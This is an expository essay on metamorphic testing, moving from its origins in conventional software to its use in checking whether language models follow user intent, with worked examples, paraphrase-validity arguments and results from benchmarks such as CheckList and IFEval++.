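# Metamorphic relations as tests of whether language models follow user intent

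## The oracle problem and how metamorphic testing works

Metamorphic testing is used to test software when no one has the right answers to compare its outputs with. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input so that the right answer should change in a predictable way or stay the same, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for conventional programs such as search routines and equation solvers. Researchers have since applied it to language software and, in the last few years, to large language models.

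Someone who types a request wants something done, and that *intent* determines which replies are acceptable, sometimes beyond the literal words. Judging whether a reply serves the intent usually takes a person. Metamorphic testing seems to remove the need for that person by rewording the request, keeping the intent the same, and checking whether the model still does the same thing. The difficulty is knowing whether the rewording preserves the intent. The matching question for the programs of 1998 had a mathematical answer, but there is none for requests in English.

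### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this a *test oracle*, a term that goes back to William Howden in 1978. For a function that adds up an invoice, the oracle is trivial, because a tester can do the sum by hand and compare. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of a program's behaviour and returns true or false. It also defines an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always returns the right verdict. Nobody has the ground truth outside trivial cases, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding a usable substitute.

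Elaine Weyuker described the problem in 1982 in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. Some programs, in a phrase that Barr and colleagues quote, are "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", and nobody would need them if the answer were already known. Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, also count a program as non-testable if an oracle exists but takes too much time to apply. The standard example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is easy to check that the path it returns is a real path. But the obvious way to confirm that no shorter one exists is to list all the paths, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the network.

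Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. In 317, it comes from a formal specification. In 245, the tester derives it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation, or known relations between runs. This group includes metamorphic testing. Another 76 use implicit signs of failure, such as crashes. The last 56 cover ways to reduce the work when a person must judge the output.

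Most of the oracles on that list don't work well for language models. Suppose a user asks, "Write a short, friendly email telling my team that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday." Nobody has a formal specification of a friendly email. Bad replies rarely crash anything, and they tend to be fluent. Comparing the model with an earlier version only shows whether the two agree. A person can judge this email well but can't review a million of them.

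Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, names four properties of language models that make the oracle problem worse: outputs are open-ended, a single input has many valid responses, behaviour depends heavily on context, and the same input can produce different outputs. Human labellers may not even agree on what counts as correct. Labelled data is also in short supply. Teams used to collect it to train their models, but a team that builds on someone else's pre-trained model does not need to, so it has no labels to test with.

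### One sine, two ways

Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give a program that computes the sine function as the prototypical example. Suppose it returns −0.5366 for sin(12), with the angle in radians. Without a trusted table or a second program, it is hard to tell whether this is right. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.8584, and checks whether it returns −0.5366 again. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the correct value of either sine.

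The relation can expose a bug in a program that computes the sine. The sine has a series expansion, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, and a careless programmer might stop after those three terms. For x = 1, the faulty program returns 0.8417, which is close enough to the true value, 0.8415, that a quick look would miss the error. For π − 1, about 2.1416, it returns 0.8800. The two outputs should be equal, but they differ by almost 0.04. This shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which is further from the true value.

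The original report by Chen and colleagues gives other examples that work the same way. They objected that testers learned from failed tests but usually did nothing more with the ones that passed. They proposed taking a passed test, assuming that the program has a bug anyway, and designing the next input to expose it. In one example, a binary search routine looks for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The routine has a bug that makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the upper half of the list, but it still correctly returns position 6. Searching for the two neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, exposes the bug because the routine finds neither.

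A second case, closer to what testers now do with prompts, concerns a program that solves systems of linear equations. The order of the equations cannot affect the solution, so swapping two of them should not change the result. Chen and colleagues took a solver with an error in the step that picks which equation to use next, gave it three equations, and got the correct solution (0, 0, 1/3). When they swapped the second and third equations, the solver reported that no solution existed. An oracle was available in this case, because a tester could substitute the solution back into the equations. But the first answer would have passed this check, and the bug would have stayed hidden.

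Checks of this kind were in use before the term "metamorphic testing" existed. Segura and colleagues point to earlier work that tested numerical programs against identities, and to fault-tolerant systems that ran a calculation on re-expressed forms of the same input. The 1998 proposal extended the idea from identities to any kind of relation.

### The definition and the four steps

Let *f* be the function that a program is supposed to compute, from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. *Metamorphic Testing*, a later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines a *metamorphic relation* as a necessary property of *f* over two or more inputs and their outputs. Formally, it is a relation R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ with n ≥ 2. The sine function, for example, always lies between −1 and 1. This property is useful, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns only one input at a time.

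Most relations in practice link two inputs and come apart into two halves, which Terragni writes as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ. If the *input relation* Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the *output relation* Rₒ must hold between the outputs. For the sine:

x₂ = π − x₁ ⇒ sin x₂ = sin x₁

Here x₁ is the *source input* and x₂ is the *follow-up input*. The tester replaces the ideal function with the actual program and checks whether the implication still holds. A *violation* is a test in which the input relation holds but the output relation does not.

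Testing then takes four steps, here for the faulty sine program and for the email:

| Step | Sine program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a source input | x₁ = 1 | "Write a short, friendly email telling my team that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday." |
| Transform it | x₂ = π − 1 | "My team's Thursday meeting is now on Friday. Write them a short, friendly email to say so." |
| Run both | 0.8417 and 0.8800 | Two emails |
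| Check the relation | Are they equal, up to rounding? No, so this is a violation. | Do the two emails tell the team the same thing, at similar length and in a similar tone? |

The right-hand column looks like the middle one but is much less secure. Someone has to confirm that the new wording in the second row asks for the same thing. Someone or something also has to judge the fourth row, because there is no simple test of whether two emails are equivalent. The third row is a problem too, because the definition treats *f* as a function with one output per input, while a language model may return a different email each time. Barr and colleagues had already observed, with the machine-learning systems of their day in mind, that plain equality is usually not enough when outputs vary from run to run.

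In exchange, the tester can run many more tests. Terragni stresses that a relation has to be written only once and can then serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated pairs.

The output relation need not be equality. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. They searched Google for "metamorphic" and got about 4.2 million results, then for "metamorphic testing" and got 8,380, so the relation held. Some relations cannot be separated into an input relation and an output relation, because the follow-up input depends on the first output. For example, if the shortest path from *a* to *b* runs through *c*, then the shortest distances from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b* must add up to the shortest distance from *a* to *b*. The tester must run the program once to find *c* before writing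 the follow-up inputs. Similarly, a tester can build a second question for a language model from its first answer.

### Necessary, not sufficient

A correct program satisfies its metamorphic relations on every input. It does not follow that a program which satisfies them is correct.

Suppose a sine program loses the minus sign and returns |sin x|. For 12 it returns 0.5366 instead of −0.5366, and for π − 12 it also returns 0.5366. These outputs satisfy the relation sin(π − x) = sin x, so the test passes. The same happens wherever the sine is negative, because both outputs are wrong in the same way. The relation sin(−x) = −sin x detects the fault, because the program returns 0.5366 for both 12 and −12. Adding relations helps only up to a point, because a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both relations, as well as sin(x + 2π) = sin x, and its output stays between −1 and 1.

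Barr and colleagues call an oracle *complete* if it accepts all behaviour that is correct according to the ground truth, and *sound* if it accepts only such behaviour. A true metamorphic relation gives an oracle that is complete but not sound, because it never rejects correct behaviour but sometimes accepts faulty behaviour.

How many faults metamorphic testing misses depends on the choice of relations, but it has worked well on conventional software. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six relations was enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect, though the relations had to be diverse. The review also reports that one simple relation revealed more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. If the statements a program never executes on a given input are deleted and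 the program is recompiled, it must behave as before on that input.

These successes carry over to language models only in part, because a metamorphic relation is defined as a necessary property, which the same review explains as one that can be "logically deduced from the algorithm". The sine identity is a theorem, and the compiler relation follows from what it means to compile a program. But there is no algorithm for writing a friendly email from which one could deduce that two wordings of a request must produce equivalent emails. Chen and Tse allow for such cases by loosening the definition so that, when the goal is to check that software serves its users, a relation may express what those users expect.

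Allowing relations that rest on expectations rather than theorems is sensible, and testing a language model against user intent is impossible without it. But an expectation, unlike a theorem, can be wrong. If the reworded request asks for something slightly different, a model that answers both versions well may still violate the relation, and the tester will record a fault that doesn't exist. The oracle then also loses completeness, its only guarantee.

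The other weakness is also just as serious. A model that answered every request with the same polite sentence would still pass every test that requires equivalent outputs.

### From classifiers to chatbots

Language researchers took up metamorphic testing before chatbots were common. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented CheckList, a procedure and software tool for testing language systems on one skill at a time, such as handling names or negation. They write that two of its three test types come from metamorphic testing.

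An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, if a program rates tweets as positive, neutral or negative, replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the rating. Such a test checks an *invariance relation*. A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should affect the output in a known way. If "You are lame." is added to the tweet, the rating should not become more positive. Another program decides whether two questions are duplicates. If both ask for the population of England, changing England to Turkey in one of them should make the answer "no". Relations that require a different output, or a shift in a stated direction, are *change relations*.

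Neither type needs labelled data, so the authors could test commercial products on unlabelled tweets to airlines. They reported a failure rate for each test, here called the *violation rate*, which is the number of violations divided by the number of tests run. When only place names changed, Google's sentiment service, as of November 2019, had a violation rate of 20.8%, compared with 7.0% for Microsoft's and 14.8% for Amazon's. When the testers added a negative phrase, the rates were 34.6% for Google, 0.8% for Microsoft and 5.0% for Amazon. Those systems are long out of date, but both types of test are still in use.

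CheckList's third type, the minimum functionality test, is an ordinary test with a known answer. The other two types check pairs of outputs, where older tests checked single answers. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), a paper on testing models that learn from examples in the prompt, describes all of CheckList this way. The third type is needed because a few labelled tweets can catch a program that calls every tweet neutral. Such a program's rating never changes, so it would pass both the place-name test and the insult test, which fails only if the rating rises by more than 0.1.

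Research on metamorphic testing has extended from programs such as sentiment classifiers, whose labels or numbers a computer can compare instantly, to large language models, which return prose, code or plans. In a May 2026 survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found 93 studies that combine the two subjects. Of these, 70 use metamorphic testing on language models and 34 use language models to help with the testing, for instance by proposing relations or writing the follow-up inputs, so 11 must do both. The number of publications increased after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and rose steeply after 2024.

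The figure of 70 may be slightly too high. The survey's discussion includes SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples several answers to one prompt and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model is making things up. This is not metamorphic testing under the 2018 definition, because the inputs do not differ. Two months before the survey appeared, Terragni still called the subject understudied and complained that hardly anyone had covered it broadly. His group's tool, LLMorph, automates 36 relations.

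Zheng and colleagues group the applications into invented facts, fairness, robustness, code, and complex systems such as agents and dialogue. They have no separate category for whether a model does what the user asked, although several categories involve it. One tool in the survey, MRSQLGen, tests this directly. It changes the wording of a user's plain-English question to a database, has the model translate both versions into the query language SQL, and compares the results of the two queries. If the results differ, at least one query has probably missed what the user wanted. Comparing database results is about as easy as comparing two sines, but comparing responses to most chatbot requests is harder.

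## When a relation is a valid test of intent

Whether a mismatch between two outputs counts against a model depends on a short argument, which can fail in two places.

### From shared intent to matching outputs

The set A(i) contains every output that would serve the user's intent *i*. If the user wants the friendly email about the meeting that moved from Thursday to Friday, A(i) contains thousands of emails. A model *f* handles a request *r* well if its output f(r) is in A(i).

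Suppose that two requests, r₁ and r₂, share the intent *i* and that the model handles both well. Then

f(r₁) ∈ A(i) and f(r₂) ∈ A(i)

and nothing more follows. One email might open with a joke and the other with the new day. To conclude that the two outputs must match, the tester needs another premise, about the comparison. Write y₁ ≈ y₂ when the comparison accepts two outputs as equivalent. The premise is that

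y₁ ≈ y₂ for all y₁ and y₂ in A(i).

A mismatch now shows that at least one output lies outside A(i), so the model has failed on at least one of the requests. This makes a violation as conclusive as it was for the sine program.

An invariance relation is a valid test of intent if the transformation preserves the intent and the comparison accepts every pair of acceptable outputs. If the transformation changes the intent, or the comparison is too strict, the test can raise a *false alarm*, reporting a violation even though both outputs are acceptable.

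Neither condition protects against missed faults. A comparison that accepts everything satisfies its condition but finds no faults. The tester wants the strictest comparison that still accepts all of A(i). Zheng and colleagues describe the same tension in their survey, between relations too weak to catch failures and relations so strong that they raise false alarms.

How hard this is depends on the task. If the user wants a tweet labelled positive, neutral or negative, A(i) usually has one member, so checking that the labels are equal is enough. A database question has many acceptable SQL queries, but they all return the same rows, so the rows can be compared instead, while no similar comparison works for the email.

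Which transformations are safe also depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic relations with a sentiment program that should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. This holds if the program has three labels, but if the user had asked for a score out of ten, the same edit should change the answer. Strictly, then, a transformation must keep A the same, and a change in the meaning of the words matters only if it changes A.

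Overly strict comparisons are a practical problem. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates to find out why scores vary so much with the wording of a prompt. Much of the variation came from the scoring, such as rigid matching that rejected correct answers phrased with synonyms. The variation fell substantially when a language model judged the answers instead. Those benchmarks had answer keys, but a strict comparison between two outputs would also reject equivalent answers that are worded differently.

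### Comparing two outputs or checking each one

A tester can run the same *checker* on two emails instead of asking whether they are equivalent. A checker is a program or model that judges a single output against a stated requirement, such as "the email names Friday as the new day" or "the email has fewer than 100 words". The emails then don't have to resemble each other. Every member of A(i) only has to pass the checker, which is much easier to arrange.

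A checker is an ordinary test oracle and doesn't need a second request. If two wordings of a request produce emails that both leave out a required mention of Friday, comparing the emails may reveal no difference, but the checker will fail both. The second wording only helps show whether the model's compliance depends on the phrasing.

Comparing outputs can catch errors that a checker misses, because a checker covers only what someone thought to write down. If one email says the meeting moved because a client is ill, but the user never mentioned a client, a checker for the day and the length will still pass it. Comparing it with the other email might reveal that the explanation was made up.

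Writing the checkers also takes work. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, built them for 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They collected candidate requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of errors, and kept those that at least one of three annotators thought important. Some checkers were short programs and others were language models. On a sample, the language models' verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time, so checkers can be reliable. But Yang and colleagues point out that no task has a fixed set of requirements, because different developers want different things.

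### Same meaning, different intent

Testers who want to preserve intent usually paraphrase, assuming that a sentence with the same meaning makes the same request. Linguists have found "the same meaning" hard to define. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, note that requiring strict logical equivalence would exclude most of what people call paraphrases. They instead accept *quasi-paraphrases*, which convey approximately the same meaning. "Their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" qualify, even though only the second is a complaint.

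Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases. Two annotators judged ten sentence pairs of each kind. They accepted 95% of synonym substitutions, 80% of swaps between a general term and a more specific one, and 30% of swaps between a device and the person operating it, as in "the plane took off" for "the pilot took off". These percentages are rough because there were so few pairs.

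The approved categories are a bigger worry for a tester than the rejected ones. In one example of making a general term specific, "Pat is flying in this weekend" becomes "Pat is flying in this Saturday". That may be close enough as a description of Pat's plans. But if a user asks an assistant to find a flight this weekend and the tester changes it to this Saturday, all the Sunday flights drop out of A(i). Bhagat and Hovy conclude that which paraphrases are useful probably depends on the application.

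Intent and literal meaning can also come apart in the other direction. These are some edits to the email request:

| Edited request | Literal meaning | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| "Write my team a short, friendly email to say that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday." | Same | Same |
| "Can you write a short, friendly email telling my team that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday?" | Different: a question about ability | Same |
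| "Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday, and my team still needs a short, friendly email about it." | Different: a statement that requests nothing | Same |
| "Write a short, friendly email telling my team that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday again." | Nearly the same | Probably different: the email might now apologise |
| The original request, after the user has mentioned that the team reads only Spanish | Same | Different: the email should be in Spanish |
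| "Write a short, friendly email telling my team that Thursday's meeting may move to Friday." | Different | Different |

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people mean more than they literally say, and he called what they convey indirectly an *implicature*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, though she doesn't say so. If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, the same answer would have meant only that she was going to work. Grice's term covers statements, but people use questions and commands indirectly in much the same way. The third edit in the table works like Barb's answer, and the example of the Spanish-reading team shows how the same words can call for something else in a new context.

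Grice observed that most conversational implicatures depend on what someone says, not how they say it, so a paraphrase usually carries the same implicature. This is a good reason to expect ordinary paraphrases to preserve intent. He made an exception for cases where the manner of speaking matters. The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* gives the sentence "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married", which suggests that they fell in love first, although the logical meaning of "and" doesn't specify an order. Someone who asks an assistant to "email the team and book the room" may also care about the order.

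Register, the level of formality, is another aspect of manner. "Pls ping the team re Friday" and "Kindly notify the team of the change to Friday" make the same request. If the user doesn't say how the email should sound, a model can reasonably take the style of the request as a hint, so a casual email for the first and a formal one for the second are both good responses. The hint matters less if the user asks for a "friendly" email. An opening such as "I'm in a rush" is stronger than a hint because it amounts to an instruction to be brief.

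Companies that build language models want them to look past the literal words of a request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells its Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy", for example, may want several. The document also mentions preferences that users might not think to state even if asked about their goals, such as keeping a program in the language they are already using. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise tells models to respect both the explicit wording of an instruction and its underlying intent. Both documents describe what the companies want and are not evidence of how the models behave. But a tester who compares only the wording of two requests is using a narrower idea of intent than the developers were.

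### Requests that leave something open

Each request so far has had a single intent that a careful reader could recover, but many requests don't. Suppose that on a Monday the user writes that the meeting has moved to "next Friday". Some people would take this to mean the Friday of that week and others the one after. The user has one of these dates in mind, but the request doesn't make clear which, so a model could reasonably write an email with either date or ask which one the user means.

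No comparison handles this case well. A comparison that flags different dates will report a violation when a model makes two reasonable guesses, and one that ignores dates will miss real mistakes about the day. A model that picks the same date every time will pass, even if that date is wrong.

Asking for clarification may be the best response, and Anthropic tells its models to do so when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI wants models to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop". If the tester accepts only a clarifying question, the test becomes easy again, because both wordings should lead the model to ask. That rule is sensible before deleting files, but less obviously right for a draft email that the user will read before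 sending, where a wrong guess does little harm and a question may be a nuisance.

A request can also be *underspecified* without containing any ambiguous phrase. Yang and colleagues use the term for prompts that omit essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. For example, "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July" doesn't specify whether the reply should mention visas or warn about the weather. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language, and earlier researchers found that conversational models respond to it in different ways, such as hedging, refusing and asking for clarification. Two outputs for such a request may therefore differ in kind, as a refusal differs from a clarifying question.

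Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's 20 requirements and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on formatting (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as weather warnings (22.9%). Success varied more from prompt to prompt for unstated requirements, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones.

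The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and the prompts differed in which requirements they stated, so this was not a test of paraphrasing. But the results suggest that paraphrase tests will find most of their violations when prompts are underspecified. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) also supports this. It compares minimal prompts with prompts that give clear instructions and define the possible labels, and argues that underspecification contributes significantly to the sensitivity that earlier researchers reported. With a minimal prompt, models often returned text that contained none of the expected labels.

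Suppose a model mentions visas for one wording of the China request and not for the other. If the traveller needs a visa, leaving it out is a fault, and the test has found a failure on something the user never mentioned. If the traveller is a Chinese citizen living abroad, both plans may be fine and the violation is a false alarm. The tester can't tell which without knowing more about the user. Yang and colleagues add that developers may want consistent behaviour even on points they don't care to specify, because it helps users learn what to expect. Such a developer has reason to fix the violation in either case, but the reason is consistency rather than user intent.

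### Changing the instruction and changing the data

Many requests contain an instruction and material to apply it to, such as "summarise this report" or "is this review positive?" The set of acceptable answers, A(i, d), then depends on both the instruction *i* and the data *d*. A tester can reword the instruction and keep *d* the same, which tests whether the model recovers the same intent from different words. The tester can also keep the instruction and change *d* to d′ in a way that should not affect which answers are acceptable, so that A(i, d) = A(i, d′).

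Much of the evidence on language models comes from tests that change the data. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used the 36 relations in LLMorph to run about 560,000 tests on three models. They define each input as a text paired with a prompt that explains the task, and they allow the transformation to change only the text. They describe changing the prompt as a separate topic outside the scope of their work.

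In one of the study's tests, GPT-4 had to decide whether the hypothesis that a man is performing follows from a premise. It answered "neutral", which was correct because the man could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase of the input, it answered that the hypothesis did follow. The model drew a wrong conclusion from the text, but the user's instruction was the same in both runs, so the error is poor evidence that it misunderstood what the user wanted. The study's average violation rate of 18% also bears on intent only indirectly, by showing how reliably models carried out an unchanged instruction.

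*MT-Teql* (2020), an early project on translating questions into SQL, transformed both the user's question and the database schema, which describes the tables and columns. A single failure rate for both kinds of change would mix failures to understand the question with failures to find the right column.

In a chat window the boundary between instruction and data is less clear, because the user enters both in the same place. If a tester puts the email request in quotation marks after "Translate into French:", its wording stays the same, but the user now wants a French sentence instead of an email. OpenAI gives quoted text, tool outputs and similar material no authority by default, so the model should not treat commands in them as instructions unless someone with authority says so. Anthropic similarly tells its models to treat instructions in a shared email as information. If a tester adds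 "Reply to everyone by noon" to an email that the user wants summarised, the model should not start replying, but the summary may well mention the deadline, so the correct output can still change.

Data can also indicate what the user wants, even when it contains no instructions. If a tester translates a Python snippet into Java but leaves the request "fix the bug" unchanged, the user's unstated preference for the language of the answer changes from Python to Java.

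### The tester's reading as a hidden oracle

Metamorphic testing needs no answer key, but a tester who declares that two requests share an intent must have some idea of what that intent is. Someone who knows what the user wants can presumably recognise a reply that provides it. On this view, the tester's reading of the request is an unwritten test oracle, and the method has only hidden the oracle problem.

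It is easier to judge whether two requests ask for the same thing than to judge an answer. For example, a tester can see that "Which customers ordered more than twice in March?" and "List the customers who placed at least three orders in March" match without knowing any customer's name. To satisfy the first condition, the tester has to recognise requests with the same intent, but doesn't have to work out which outputs belong to A(i).

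Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a related claim in *INTENTEST*, which uses a language model to filter reworded tasks. They say that checking a task against a given intent is typically easier than inferring the intent from scratch. That is plausible, but their tool creates each task to fit a known intent. With a real user's request, someone has to infer the intent before anything can be checked against it.

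For database questions, a tester can break the judgement into small parts. *SQLStructEval* (2026) used a language model to write paraphrases, then checked them by hand. It discarded any that changed the columns requested, the filters, the comparisons, the sorting or the limit on results, along with any that added a condition, dropped a necessary one or made the question more ambiguous. A similar list for the email might cover the recipients, the news, the length and the tone, but it would be less complete because no schema defines everything that a request for an email could specify.

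The reply is strongest when the question is easy to read and the answer is hard to find. It is much weaker for a short email, which a person can judge about as quickly as a pair of requests. It can also be hard to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Bhagat and Hovy's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Testers can still save effort, since they can check a pair of requests once and reuse it for every later model.

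The objection is stronger against the second condition. To choose a comparison that accepts every acceptable pair, the tester must know which differences between outputs don't matter to the user, and that is knowledge about A(i). For the customer list, row order doesn't matter unless the user asked for sorting. For the email, someone must decide whether an added apology is harmless. Deciding this once for each kind of task is far less work than writing an answer key for every request. But these decisions are still judgements about what users want, and a wrong one can cause false alarms or missed faults in every test that relies on it.

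## Rephrasing the instruction

Rephrasing an instruction is the most direct way to test whether a model follows intent, provided both versions ask for the same thing. Recent studies need thousands of paired instructions, so language models now write most of the paraphrases and do much of the checking, and their mistakes can cause false alarms.

### Early work on prompt sensitivity

Researchers first treated the effect of wording as a nuisance in benchmarking. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Same Question, Different Answers*. In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues ran a large comparison of prompt variants and argued that benchmarks should use several wordings of each instruction.

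Also in 2024, Bowen Cao and colleagues built RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark that tests models on the least favourable wording of each request. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), they found that even strong models did much worse on their worst prompts, and that it was often impossible to predict which prompts those would be.

Worst-case scores are closer to what a user cares about, because someone who types a request once, in whatever words come to mind, gets no benefit from a good average over twelve wordings. But a worst-case score can fall but never rise as the tester adds wordings, so two such scores are comparable only if they cover the same number of wordings.

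### Writing and screening paraphrases

The oldest method is to write templates by hand, such as "Answer using exactly N words" and "Do not use more or fewer than N words". A person can inspect every template, but each set fits only one kind of request. Back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) works on any text, but the tester has little influence over what changes. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) uses back-translation as a control. Most of the recent studies discussed here use a language model to write the paraphrases.

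Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to reword a question without changing its meaning, and gave it a tip such as reordering the clauses or using safe synonyms. They discarded rewordings that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked whether each version implied the other, which should catch details that the rewording had added or lost.

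Five annotators judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% to 98.0% of them, depending on the dataset. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 13 models in the study were on average 3.3 to 6.4 points less accurate on reworded GSM8K problems than on the originals. If most of the disputed 7.6% were faulty paraphrases, they could explain much of that drop.

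A stricter filter supports this suspicion for the stronger models. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, agreement with people on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. They also measured the mismatch rate, the share of problems on which a model's result for the original wording differs from its most common result across all the wordings. With the stricter filter, it fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.68% to 13.10% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases probably cause violations in strong and weak models alike, so they make up a larger share of a strong model's violations, and screening that is adequate for testing a weak model may be too loose for a stronger one.

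Some kinds of rewording are also harder to screen than others. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two language models rewrite short passages in five ways, had people check 4,452 of the results, and then built automatic filters. Of the paraphrases that the filters accepted, people had approved 88.7% of those that changed prepositions, 66.6% of those that substituted synonyms, and only 42.6% of those that switched between active and passive. The annotators could also reject a paraphrase for sounding unnatural or making unrequested edits, so the rejection rates overstate the drift in meaning. Still, some attempts to change the voice deleted relevant content.

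Testers who know what a request must contain can be more specific about what a rewording should keep. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts. The model was told to keep the setting, the numbers, the order of the options and several other details. Two other models then checked each rewording on four criteria, and the researchers excluded it if either model objected on any of them. The researchers also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no edit that changed the meaning, then tested the remaining 262 pairs.

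### IFEval++

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, applied rephrasing to instructions on a large scale. They started from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The requirements fall into 25 types, such as a minimum length, a number of bullet points, or a reply without commas. For each prompt, a language model wrote nine "cousin prompts", three for each of three kinds of edit. The result, IFEval++, has 541 cases, each with ten related prompts.

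| Prompt | What it asks for | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
| Rephrasing | A blog-style article about sleeping well, at least 400 words long | At least 400 words |
| Added constraint | The original post, in plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed requirement | A blog post about sleeping well, with around 450 words | Around 450 words |

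A faulty cousin prompt would make a model look unreliable, so Dong and colleagues built a validity checker. They showed GPT-5-mini each new prompt together with the code that would score the replies, and it flagged any prompt that seemed unclear, impossible to satisfy or at odds with the code. To test the checker, they planted errors in prompts. It caught 898 of 900 while they were refining its instructions, and then 2,997 of another 3,000. Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones. The checking also revealed errors in the original benchmark, IFEval. One prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the scoring code required fewer than six. Dong and colleagues corrected such prompts before testing any models.

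The checker's criteria do not include whether a rephrased prompt keeps the original's meaning. This matters less than it would in a test that compares two replies, because a program checks each reply separately. A paraphrase that slightly changed the topic of the blog post would still fairly test the word limit. For the same reason, IFEval++ can't show whether the model wrote about the right topic.

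The score for one case is

reliable@k = 1 if pass(y₁) + pass(y₂) + … + pass(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise,

where pass(y) is 1 if the reply meets the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark score is the average over all 541 cases. If k = 1, only the original prompt counts, and reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy. Because the original is always among the k prompts, accuracy minus reliable@k is the share of cases in which the model passed the original and failed at least one variant.

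Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on all ten. In relative terms this is a drop of 18.3%, while the largest drop, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, was 61.8%. Separate scores for each kind of edit, which count the original and three variants, show where the failures come from:

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With added constraints | With changed requirements | All ten prompts |
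|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Only the rephrasings test an invariance relation in the strict sense. Replacing "at least 400 words" with "around 450" changes what the user wants, because a 700-word post satisfies the first request and fails the second. A model that interprets both requests correctly may still pass the first and fail the second if the second is harder to meet. In a pilot experiment on word limits, Dong and colleagues found that "around" was harder for models than "at least" or "at most". GPT-5's headline drop is 17.5 points, or about 95 cases, but with rephrasings alone it is 5.5 points, or about 30 cases.

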